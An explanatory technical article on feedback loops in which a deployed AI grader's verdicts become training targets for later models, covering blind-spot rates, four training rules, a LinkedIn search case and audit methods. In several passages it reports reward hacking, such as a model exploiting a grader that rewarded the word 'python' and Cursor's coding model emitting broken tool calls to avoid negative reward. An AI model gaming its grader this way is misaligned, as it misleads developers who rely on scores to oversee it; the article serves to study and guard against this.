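# When a deployed grader's judgments become the next model's training targets

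## The loop and its parts

Companies that run AI systems often use a second AI system to check the first. For example, when a customer asks a chatbot a question, a language model writes an answer and another program scores it before it goes out. That program may be a classifier, a verifier that checks solutions, a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer), or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. Here, "grader" means any automatic scorer of a model's outputs.

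A developer with a deployed grader soon has a large store of graded outputs, which it can use to train the next version of the model. That version then answers users, the grader scores its answers, and the new scores are used to train the version after it. The grader now serves both as a gate, deciding which outputs reach users, and as a source of training targets, determining what the next model learns to produce. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of language models as judges, distinguishes three functions for them: evaluating performance, improving models and constructing data. In this kind of loop, one grader performs all three.

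### One request, followed through

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) describe the loop in its simplest form. They study cascades, in which a cheap model answers every query and an expensive one answers only when the cheap model's answer looks bad. They call the cheap model the student, the grader the verifier, and the system that writes replacement answers the teacher. The teacher and verifier are often the same large model.

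Suppose a user asks how much paint a room needs, and the model answers nine litres. The grader receives the question and the answer and returns "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, the user gets the model's answer. If it rejects, the teacher writes a new answer and the user gets that one. Other systems block a rejected output without replacing it. The system logs the question, the model's answer, the verdict and any replacement.

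Once enough requests have accumulated, the developer turns the log into training targets. A target can be an answer to imitate, the preferred answer in a pair, or a reward to raise. The developer retrains the model on these targets and deploys the result, which completes one round, also called a generation. A corrective loop retrains only on the teacher's replacements for rejected outputs. A self-training loop retrains on the model's own accepted outputs. Rajput and colleagues study a version that also retrains on the teacher's corrections.

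The grader will make mistakes in both directions. Take an invented batch of 1,000 requests, of which the model gets 200 wrong:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 760 | 40 |
| Answer is wrong | 60 | 140 |

The 40 correct answers in the right-hand column are false rejects. Each is replaced unnecessarily and enters a corrective loop's training data as if the model had made a mistake. The 60 wrong answers in the left-hand column lie in the grader's blind spot, the set of wrong outputs that it accepts. The blind-spot rate, β, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the grader accepts, here 60 out of 200, or 0.3. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 60 out of 820, or about 7 per cent. Users receive 60 wrong answers per thousand requests through the blind spot, plus any mistakes the teacher makes in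 its 180 replacements.

Even a strong grader can have blind spots, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) traces some of the problem to what developers show the grader. Standard grader templates have no place for the system prompt, the policy the model was meant to follow, or the tools it called. A grader without the policy is unlikely to catch a well-written answer that violates it.

### The training signal never touches the truth

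V is the grader's verdict on an answer, and O is whether the answer is actually right or wrong. In the formal account by Rajput and colleagues, the corrective loop's training set contains every request for which V was "reject", paired with the teacher's answer. The self-training loop adds every request for which V was "accept", paired with the model's own answer. Neither rule uses O. It exists only in the analysis, because a developer who could check it on every request would use it as the grader.

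The training signal depends only on the grader's verdict, not on whether the answer is correct. The loop therefore treats the 60 wrong answers among the 820 accepted in the table exactly as it treats the 760 right ones. A corrective loop leaves these wrong answers uncorrected, while a self-training loop uses them as examples to copy.

The loop does get some information about what is correct, but only indirectly. People may have checked the grader against their own judgments when they built it, and a good teacher's corrections will mostly be right. But the teacher corrects only outputs that the grader has rejected. Training on those corrections may also fix some errors that the grader accepts, since a model that improves at one kind of problem often improves at similar ones. The loop isn't designed to do this, though, and wouldn't detect it if it happened. To find the errors that the grader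 accepts, a developer needs an independent audit, which checks sampled outputs against a source of truth that isn't used to filter outputs or train the model.

The same structure can lead to overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the grader's score after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. It can also spread habits of style as well as factual errors. If a grader scores some turn of phrase too highly, models trained on its judgments will use that phrase more often, as in OpenAI's goblin case.

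### Why developers close the loop

Human judgment is slow and expensive relative to the volume of output. Expert annotators put substantial effort into covering the few thousand outputs in the corpora behind *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, and a deployed system can produce that many in seconds. A cascade also saves money on training examples, because it already calls a stronger model whenever it rejects the cheap model's answer, rightly or wrongly. Reusing the stronger model's answer for training adds little cost, and if the cheap model improves, the system calls the expensive one less often.

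Consistency is another motive. Using one rubric for both serving and training keeps engineers from training a model towards one idea of quality and then blocking its outputs under another. *Policy-Grounded Dynamic Facet Suggestions for Job Search*, a 2026 paper from LinkedIn, describes an example. Product managers label a small seed set, and once a language-model judge agrees with people acceptably well, it labels data at scale. Those labels are used both as the evaluation benchmark and to train the small models that run in production. This is convenient, but the benchmark and the training data share the same mistakes.

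### A production case: LinkedIn search

LinkedIn has documented a larger system of this kind for its job and people search. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator with three components: a written policy that defines a relevant result, a few hundred precedents labelled by experts on the product team, and a language-model judge that applies the policy. The judge grades each pair of query and document from 0 to 4. The main results come from documents graded 3 or 4, and the system automatically suppresses those graded 0 or 1.

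The first judge was OpenAI's o3 model, which was too expensive for routine use. The team had it grade samples of production traffic, along with more ambitious queries of the sort the new search was meant to support. They then trained a smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, on 312,000 of the resulting examples. The large judge costs 92 times as much to run as the small one, and human graders would cost at least 154 times as much, assuming the lowest pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace.

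The small judge then does both jobs. A daily pipeline samples live results and can grade more than 100 million pairs in a week, so engineers can compare variants and watch for faults. The team also distilled the judge's decisions into a still smaller model that ranks live results and acts as the gatekeeper, handling more than 10,000 queries a second. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* that the judge's grades are used to train both candidate retrieval and ranking, and that the same evaluation framework governs launch decisions. For job search, they expanded the labelled data from 200,000 pairs to 8 million before the gains stopped.

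The benefits look real. During one production incident, the rate of poor matches, as counted by the judge, rose 40 per cent in a week, while the nearest measure based on user behaviour barely moved. In two successive experiments with job alerts, the new ranking model cut the poor-match rate by 28.9 and 50.9 per cent, and LinkedIn's daily active users rose by 0.12 and 0.13 per cent. These figures deserve different weights because the judge whose grades trained the ranker also counted the poor matches. A fall in that count could partly reflect a ranker that has learned the judge's errors. The rise in daily users is measured without the judge, but it shows whether people come back and is weak evidence of whether a given result was right.

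Le and colleagues use a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses to measure how closely the small judge matches people. Kappa discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. The small judge reaches 0.72 against human experts for job search and 0.73 for people search, while the experts reach 0.78 and 0.83 against each other. Borisyuk and colleagues report 0.77 for the small judge, but the SAGE paper gives that figure for its large teacher on people search, so the lower number is safer to use.

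LinkedIn's arrangement differs from the simple loop in two ways. The model being trained mostly ranks existing documents instead of writing answers. Experts also keep revising the policy and the precedents, so the judge is not a fixed grader, one whose weights and instructions stay the same from round to round. Some of the revisions start from the judge's disagreements with human labels. Reviewers rechecked those labels and changed them where the human had missed something. Agreement on people search rose from 0.67 to 0.71 at that step. The corrections may all have been right, but reviewing disagreements can't catch cases where the judge and the expert made the same mistake.

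In a second example, from a recommendation system, *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a language-model judge that curates data and monitors performance. The system's developers found that such judges become less reliable as user behaviour shifts, so at each major version update they collect new expert labels, compare them with the judge's verdicts, and retrain the judge if its accuracy has dropped.

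### Where the idea came from

The general theory is older than the language-model practice. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change the data they later learn from. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate, and thereby makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ, then retraining repeats one step:

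θ(next) = the parameters with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θ(current)).

A model that retraining leaves unchanged is "performatively stable". It fits the data that its own deployment produces, but it may not be the best model available. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on a fixed feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's prediction, with strength ε. Retraining settles at μ/(1−ε), but loss is lowest at μ/(1−2ε). When both strengths are 0.2, these values are 0.25 and about 0.33. A developer watching a graded loop therefore can't conclude that a model is good just because it has stopped changing between rounds.

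Hardt (2026) has since proved, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, that suitably regularised or normalised retraining converges on the direction of whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, even if that part is weak. If a click depends 90 per cent on display position and 10 per cent on item quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. That is desirable, but a fixed grader's standard, including its errors, is also independent of the model. The same reasoning suggests that retraining on the grader's labels would settle on that standard.

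The language-model branch begins with self-training on filtered outputs. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model of 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning on many questions, trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. The model scored 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, against 73.0 for a model 30 times larger. The filter compared only the final answer with the known correct one, so bad reasoning that happened to reach the right option passed. The loop also stalled because the model learned nothing from problems it failed. *STaR* addressed this by showing the model the correct answer and having it reason backwards, a forerunner of the replacements in the corrective loop.

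Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) followed in 2023. As *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) recounts, the model generates a large set of outputs in a Grow step, then trains in an Improve step on those that a reward model scores well. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified this into alternating rounds of generating and improving. When a learned reward model does the filtering, it can consistently miss some errors in the final answer too.

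*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, brought AI judgments into preference training. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to about ten written principles, and the developers trained on the rewrites. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one under a principle. Those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model that supplied the reward. The researchers named this second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system rather than people supplies the preference labels or rewards. One motive was speed, since developers no longer had to collect new human labels when they changed the objective. The researchers also warned that the method further automates decisions and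 quite possibly obscures them. The AI feedback trained the assistant but did not filter live traffic, and crowdworkers judged the results, so an outside check remained.

### How the loop differs from model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the degradation of generative models as developers use more and more synthetic data to train successive generations. In the standard case, each model learns from an unfiltered sample of the previous model's output, and rare material gets lost over the generations. Hardt shows that in an idealised setting with unlimited data and perfect fitting, a model trained only on its own output does not change. Collapse must therefore come from conditions this setting leaves out, chiefly finite samples and imperfect training.

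A grader can keep a model from degrading when it trains on its own output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degenerated badly without a filter, but when a verifier discarded poor samples they grew sharper, until they looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) showed that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news.

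Filtering with a grader can prevent collapse, but it does not protect the model from the grader's own errors. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, filtered retraining ends at the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer the verifier treats as right. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Unfiltered recursion loses variety throughout, and the loss is visible in the digits. Rajput and colleagues argue that in a graded loop, by contrast, the grader's blind spot determines which of the model's errors training reinforces, so error concentrates where the filter cannot detect it.

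## Turning verdicts into training targets

The same grading mistake has different consequences under different training rules, so a log of graded outputs isn't enough to determine what the next model will learn. Four rules are common: imitating accepted outputs, imitating a teacher's replacements for rejected ones, training on pairs of answers, and using the grader's score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

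### One batch under four rules

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct. Another 200 contain errors the grader usually detects, such as arithmetic mistakes. The last 100 contain errors it never detects, such as breaches of a policy that the grader's instructions leave out.

| | Outputs | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Wrong, usually seen | 200 | 20 | 180 |
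| Wrong, never seen | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

The grader accepts 120 of the 300 wrong outputs, so β is 0.40. Its precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 630 out of 750, or 84 per cent. Its recall, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, is 630 out of 700, or 90 per cent.

In self-training, the model learns to imitate the 750 accepted outputs, of which 16 per cent are wrong. That is lower than the original batch's 30 per cent, but the share of items with unseen errors rises from 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

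Imitating the teacher gives a corrective set of 250 items, 70 of which replace answers that were already right. The set includes none of the 100 unseen errors. If the teacher is wrong one time in ten, the set also contains 25 wrong targets.

When the developer trains on pairs of outputs, the result depends on how the outputs are matched. If accepted outputs were matched with rejected ones at random, about 60 per cent of pairs would rank a right answer above a wrong one and 4 per cent would do the reverse. The rest would pair two right answers or two wrong ones. In real pairs, both outputs answer the same prompt, so the shares will differ. A developer can also pair each rejected output with the teacher's replacement and prefer the replacement, in which case 70 of the 250 pairs train the model away from a correct answer.

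Reinforcement learning can use all 1,000 outputs. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, then on average a correct output earns 0.9 and an error of a kind the grader can detect earns 0.1, but an error of a kind it cannot detect always earns 1. Where the model could give either a correct answer or an undetectable error, the error earns slightly more on average.

| Rule | Wrong output the grader accepts | Correct output the grader rejects | Data that goes unused |
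|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate accepted outputs | Becomes an example to copy | Drops out of training | All rejected outputs |
| Imitate replacements | Gets no correction | Gives way to the teacher's answer | All accepted outputs |
| Train on pairs | Becomes the preferred answer if its partner scores lower | Becomes the dispreferred answer if its partner scores higher | Prompts whose answers all score the same |
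| Use the score as a reward | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely | Groups of answers with equal rewards |

### Imitating accepted outputs: precision against recall

A developer who trains on accepted outputs can filter loosely and keep more data, or strictly and keep cleaner data. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice by changing the filter while keeping the training method fixed. The model's task was to write a complete video game for the Godot engine from a one-paragraph brief. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 reference projects, had it generate new ones, filtered these and retrained.

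The strict filter kept a project only if the engine launched it without parsing, loading or resource errors. The lenient filter checked only that the engine could open the project and quit, which it can do even when the game's scripts are broken. Of 888 candidates, the lenient filter accepted 887 and the strict one 73.

Each filter then supplied 67 projects for one round of training. The 25 test tasks came from kinds of game the model had never trained on. Before the round, 8.8 per cent of the model's projects launched cleanly. The strict filter raised this to 13.6 per cent, while the lenient filter left it almost unchanged at 8.6 per cent, because 54 of its 67 projects were broken. Adding 67 duplicates of reference projects instead lowered the rate to 5.6 per cent, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. After three rounds with the strict filter, the rate reached 42.2 per cent.

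The strict filter checked the same property as the main test, so the filter missed nothing that the test measured. But a game that launches may still be bad, so Zhou and colleagues had a separate judge, not used in training, count the projects that both launched and matched their brief. That number rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds.

A second experiment puts a price on imprecision. The model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote solutions to programming problems, and hidden tests established which were correct. The researchers held the training set at 1,300 generated solutions and varied the share that passed every test:

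| Share of training solutions that were correct | Gain on held-out problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost proportional to precision. At that rate, the self-training set in the 1,000-output example would give about 84 per cent of the gain from clean data. That may be optimistic, since most of the set's 120 errors are of one kind, which the model could learn as a pattern.

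Low recall did much less harm than low precision. With the training set fixed at 944 solutions, replacing a quarter of them with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points (95 per cent interval, 0.95 to 2.23). Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct solutions and filling the set from the rest lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This result depends on having enough correct solutions left to fill the training set, and at least some for every problem. A grader that rejects a whole class of correct answers, such as those in an unfamiliar format, would leave some problems with none. Strictness also takes more computing time: the strict launch filter needed about 12 candidates for each one it accepted. But generating more candidates didn't make up for a loose filter. On the programming problems, quadrupling the candidates added 1.62 points when a solution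 had to pass every test, but made no clear difference when the filter instead admitted solutions that passed at least half the tests but not all.

But raising a grader's threshold won't always raise its precision. Suppose a higher threshold in the example cuts the accepted correct outputs from 630 to 400 and the accepted visible errors from 20 to 5. All 100 unseen errors still pass, so precision falls from 84 to 79 per cent. The developer needs a grader that can detect those errors, perhaps one that is given the missing policy.

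Imitation also discards every failed answer, and the answers it keeps come disproportionately from easy prompts. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled answers to 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard for the model. An exact checker accepted 7,961 answers, only 595 of them to hard problems. The model therefore had few examples of the problems it most needed to learn, even though the checker made no mistakes.

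### Imitating the teacher's replacements

False rejects can do harm under this rule because the model learns to abandon a method that worked, even if the teacher's answer is just as right. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, discourages valid solutions that differ from the teacher's preferred approach.

The teacher may also be wrong, especially on hard prompts. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) describes a safeguard that samples several teacher answers to each prompt and uses the teacher only on prompts where enough of those answers pass a check. But if the loop's own grader does the checking, it will still pass the kinds of teacher error it misses.

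The corrective set contains only rejected work, and the lack of ordinary successes to balance it may matter more. Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned student models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on such sets, using teachers from the same model family and from a different one. The students got worse whichever teacher was used, and repeated training eventually left them unable to produce answers in the right format. These were single runs on small models, but they don't support the assumption that a stronger model's corrections must help.

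In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a different form of teaching. In their method, the student writes an attempt and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or fragment of text. They trained each student on competition mathematics problems it had failed at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. They left out a ninth, which appeared only to recover from an earlier drop. The same training code raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent on easier problems.

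Their explanation is that a teacher can reinforce a fault by continuing the attempt that contains it. Replacing the whole attempt avoids this, but accuracy still fell by 11.7 points in a single run when they had the student imitate reference solutions directly. The main test had only 30 problems, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

Some of the damage may come from updating the model in steps that are too large. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. At the higher rate, average scores on unrelated tasks fell by 11 to 14 points. At the lower rate, they changed by at most 1.3 points, and with a suitable training objective the student learned the target task just as well. Who wrote the answers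 mattered much less. They didn't restrict training to failures, so the result may not carry over to a corrective set, but a lower learning rate is worth trying there.

### Training on pairs

The usual method for pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the dispreferred one. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(kΔ)

Here Δ is a difference in log-probabilities that measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. The constant k controls the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

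If the grader prefers a wrong answer to a right one, the first update points exactly opposite to the correct one. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows that these reversals can gain influence as the model improves. Once the model favours the right answer by Δ, the reversed pair produces an update e^(kΔ) times as large as the correctly ordered pair would.

Developers often sample many answers to a prompt to find one that the grader accepts. This can put many wrong answers on the preferred side. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics prompts by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer. Human experts judged 28 per cent of the accepted answers wrong when two attempts were enough, 35 per cent when it took three or four, and 49 per cent when it took five to eight. Two language-model judges found about a quarter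 to a half as many errors.

Hard prompts are dangerous because most of the answers the grader accepts can be wrong. Suppose the grader has the same error rates as in the 1,000-output example, but the model is right only one time in ten. Of every 100 answers, the grader accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 36 of the 90 wrong ones, so 80 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

Rao and colleagues instead sample two answers per prompt. They pair the answers if one is right and one wrong, and discard them if both are right. If both are wrong, the model corrects a failed attempt using the true answer, and the correction becomes the preferred answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method averaged 22.2 per cent on five mathematics tests using 6,197 pairs, while sampling 16 answers per prompt averaged 20.7 per cent using 16,241 pairs. The true answer is rarely available in a deployed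 loop, so a developer would have to use a teacher's replacement answer and accept the teacher's mistakes.

### A good grader that made the model worse

Lin's main experiment tested whether a grader that works for one task can safely supply preference pairs for another. For each question about an image, a model being trained wrote four answers, and a grader, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them without seeing the correct answer. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the dispreferred one.

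On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, a 4-billion-parameter model graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 65.4 to 75.0 per cent on questions used in training, and from 65.0 to 73.0 per cent on held-out questions. Lin then applied the same method to MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, using three models and both graders. Across the six combinations, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by an average of 1.42 points on held-out ones, a decline that a developer who checked only the training questions would have missed.

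The pairs were poor. For the model and grader that had succeeded on MathVista, only 41 per cent of the preferred MMMU answers were correct, and 12 per cent of pairs were reversals. Ranking also forces a choice even when all four answers are wrong, as they were in 42 per cent of cases.

Grading errors explain only part of the failure. When Lin used true labels to order the pairs, accuracy rose by 6.67 points on the training questions but by only 0.80 on held-out ones. Most of the gap between training and held-out results therefore came from the model learning things that didn't carry over to new questions. The grader's errors turned that small average gain into a loss, lowering held-out accuracy by about 2.2 points.

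Lin repaired this part of the damage with a simple filter, keeping a pair only if the grader gave the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. For the same model and grader, the share of preferred answers that were correct rose from 41 to 64 per cent, and reversals fell from 12.0 to 4.6 per cent. Across the six combinations, the average held-out result became a gain of 0.98 points, and filtered training beat unfiltered training in all six.

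In a wider pool of pairs, keeping the 40 per cent with the largest gaps between the two scores reduced the share of correct preferred answers from 52 to 47 per cent. Keeping the same number of pairs, but choosing those whose preferred answers scored highest, raised the share to 87 per cent. A large gap may mean only that the rejected answer was terrible.

The held-out set had 200 questions, so one point is about two answers. Lin also ran each of the two larger models with one random seed. The filter's consistent advantage is therefore better evidence than the exact size of any gain.

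### Using the score as a reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader accepts six answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer in that group, training pushes the model away from it three times as hard as it pushes the model toward any one accepted answer. If the grader accepts all eight, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if some of the answers are wrong.

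Learning from failures can be valuable when the grader is accurate. Chaudhry compared GRPO with imitation, using the same prompts and the same exact checker. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on held-out problems. On one set of prompts, imitation closed about 30 per cent of the gap when it was run for three rounds, each with fresh answers from the latest model. The experiment used one synthetic task and one small model, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks or models.

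The harm an inaccurate grader does depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In theory, they scale the training signal by 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, which would halve it in the 1,000-output example (1 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.50). But the errors in that example aren't random, because the grader always accepts one kind of faulty output. The review found that errors the model can trigger at will may halt or undo progress. In one controlled test, a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate grader.

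In practice, false accepts often repeat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of software tests accepts the same wrong program every time. This doesn't always cause harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which such tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without changing held-out accuracy. In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), however, reinforcement learning with an existing set of tests lowered a coding model's overall performance, while stronger tests raised it.

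False rejects do more harm under this rule. Zhou and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with GRPO, introducing each kind of error at a rate of 25 per cent. By the true tests, 69.6 per cent of the model's training outputs were correct with a clean grader, 62.9 per cent with false accepts and 60.8 per cent with false rejects. On held-out problems, the difference between the two kinds of error was too uncertain to show which was worse. By contrast, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports more harm from false accepts. In its code-generation tests, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, the model solved 14.6 per cent of problems when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 per cent when most were false rejects, against 20.8 per cent with a perfect grader.

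Discarding data can also distort the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor's coding model learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It learned this because the developers had excluded such calls from training, so they never earned a negative reward.

### Choosing a rule

Imitating accepted outputs suits a developer with a precise grader and plenty of outputs. It needs no teacher, and a false reject does little harm as long as similar correct answers are accepted. The developer should check precision separately on hard prompts, where accepted answers are most likely to be wrong, and make sure the filter hasn't removed whole topics or styles.

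If the grader misses many errors but the teacher is reliable, training on the teacher's replacements is safer than self-training. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, 25 per cent of delivered answers were still wrong after repeated corrective rounds, against 30 per cent with self-training. Their real student models got worse, which is a reason to start with a low learning rate and mix in verified answers to ordinary prompts. Filling the set with unverified outputs that the grader accepted would put the errors it misses back into training.

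Pairs make sense when the grader can compare answers to the same prompt more reliably than it can judge one alone, as is often true of tone or clarity. They also let the model learn from rejected answers. Lin's results support keeping only pairs whose preferred answer scores well on its own, and testing on questions not used in training. With that filter, DPO reached 54.0 per cent on held-out MMMU questions, against 53.1 for simply imitating the preferred answers, so most of the benefit came from the filter.

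Using the score as a reward offers the largest gains when an exact or nearly exact checker exists, as for some mathematics and code. It is the riskiest rule when the model can discover what the grader wrongly accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward can then rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the errors the grader accepts. A developer who chooses this rule therefore needs an independent audit from the start.

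In the 1,000-output example, training on replacements is the best choice, provided that the teacher corrects most of the 180 rejected errors. Self-training would copy all 100 errors that the grader cannot detect, and reinforcement learning would favour them over correct answers. If the grader could reject those 100 errors too, its precision would be 97 per cent, and self-training or reinforcement learning would be the better choice.

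## Measuring the errors the grader cannot see

The blind-spot rate β was given in the 1,000-output example, but a developer running a real system can't read it from the grader's log. Before launch, the developer can estimate β on a set of problems with known answers. Once the loop is running, the developer has to estimate it by auditing live outputs.

### Estimating β before launch

Rajput and colleagues call their method a wind tunnel. They test the grader on tasks where the truth is available, but withhold the truth from it. Suitable tasks are those a program can check cheaply, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with thorough tests. A developer can apply the method in five steps:

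1. Collect problems that neither the model nor the grader has trained on, and store the true answers separately.
2. Have the model that will go live answer every problem under production settings.
3. Give the grader each problem and answer, using its production prompt, but leave out the true answer.
4. Compare each verdict with the truth and count the four combinations: right or wrong, accepted or rejected.
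5. Divide the accepted wrong answers by all the wrong answers to get β, and the rejected correct answers by all the correct answers to get the false-reject rate. Attach a 95 per cent interval to both.

Rajput and colleagues hold everything about the grader constant, including its version, prompt and random seed, and store its verdicts so that identical outputs always get the same verdict. Any change in β between rounds then comes from the model's outputs. They also keep the evaluation problems separate from those used to produce training data, and never use the true answers to route requests or train the model.

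Only wrong answers count towards β, so the sample has to be larger than it first appears. On 300 problems, a model that is right 75 per cent of the time gives 75 wrong answers, enough to estimate a β near 0.5 with an interval about 22 points wide. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time gives only 15, and the interval is about 45 points wide. Getting 100 wrong answers from that model would take about 2,000 problems. Harder problems produce wrong answers at a higher rate, but β on them may differ from β on ordinary traffic.

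### What the wind tunnel found

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the graders were three OpenAI models. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

In the first experiment, Rajput and colleagues used a single inexpensive grader, GPT-4o mini, and varied the size of the model answering GSM8K problems. β rose from 0.12 (95 per cent interval, 0.08 to 0.17) at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) at 14 billion. The intervals for the three largest models overlap, so β seems to level off from about 7 billion. The researchers attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler errors, which are harder for any given grader to catch.

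A larger model also makes fewer errors, which could have offset the rise in β but probably didn't here. Each model got between about 70 and 170 of its 300 answers wrong. If the smallest model was near the top of that range and the 14-billion-parameter model near the bottom, undetected errors rose from about 7 to about 13 per cent of all answers. In that case, upgrading the model but not the grader would have sent users more undetected errors.

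*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that graders rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong answers as the models writing them became stronger. This held across three domains and for nearly all the graders tested. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Graders remained good at recognising correct answers, so a test that used mostly correct answers would not have shown the decline.

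The second experiment kept the 7-billion-parameter model and varied the grader, using 200 hard MATH problems:

| Grader | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.17 |

The stronger graders caught nearly all the wrong answers, but they sent many problems to the expensive model. GPT-4.1 escalated 46 per cent, although only 39 per cent of the answers were wrong. Those figures imply that it rejected about 18 of the 122 correct answers. Most of the escalations came from giving a weak model hard problems, since a perfect grader would still have escalated 39 per cent. Rajput and colleagues therefore put too much blame on the grader when they conclude that shrinking the blind spot gives up the saving the cascade was meant to provide. The interval for the escalation rate, 39 to 53 per cent, also just reaches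 the true error rate.

In each round of the third experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K problems, GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and the researchers retrained the model on a teacher's corrections. The grader's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3 per cent in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent, between 5 and 11 times as high. Without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13 per cent.

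The grader's estimate reflects little more than its objections to the teacher's replacements, because it has already accepted every other delivered answer. The true rate includes both the errors the grader accepted and the teacher's mistakes. A developer could still use a jump in the rejection rate to detect that a model is failing in obvious ways, but not to find the errors that the grader accepts.

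The closed loop ran with only one training seed, so another run might follow a different path, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The two grader experiments involved no training, so they don't have this weakness. All the tasks were mathematics, all the models came from one family, and all the graders came from one company. Newer graders would probably catch more of these particular errors. Corrective training never improved any model, so the closed-loop figures describe a loop that was damaging its model. Rajput and colleagues predict that a working loop leaves a floor of undetected error, but they could test this only in theory and simulation.

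### When no program can check the answer

Many products produce summaries, advice or prose that no program can mark right or wrong. One way to test a grader on such text is to take pairs of answers that people have already ranked, add a flaw or a distraction, and see whether its choice changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, did this for 12 kinds of irrelevant feature. For example, they made the worse answer longer, more confident or better formatted, or added a note that most people preferred it. They then counted how many of the grader's originally correct choices became wrong.

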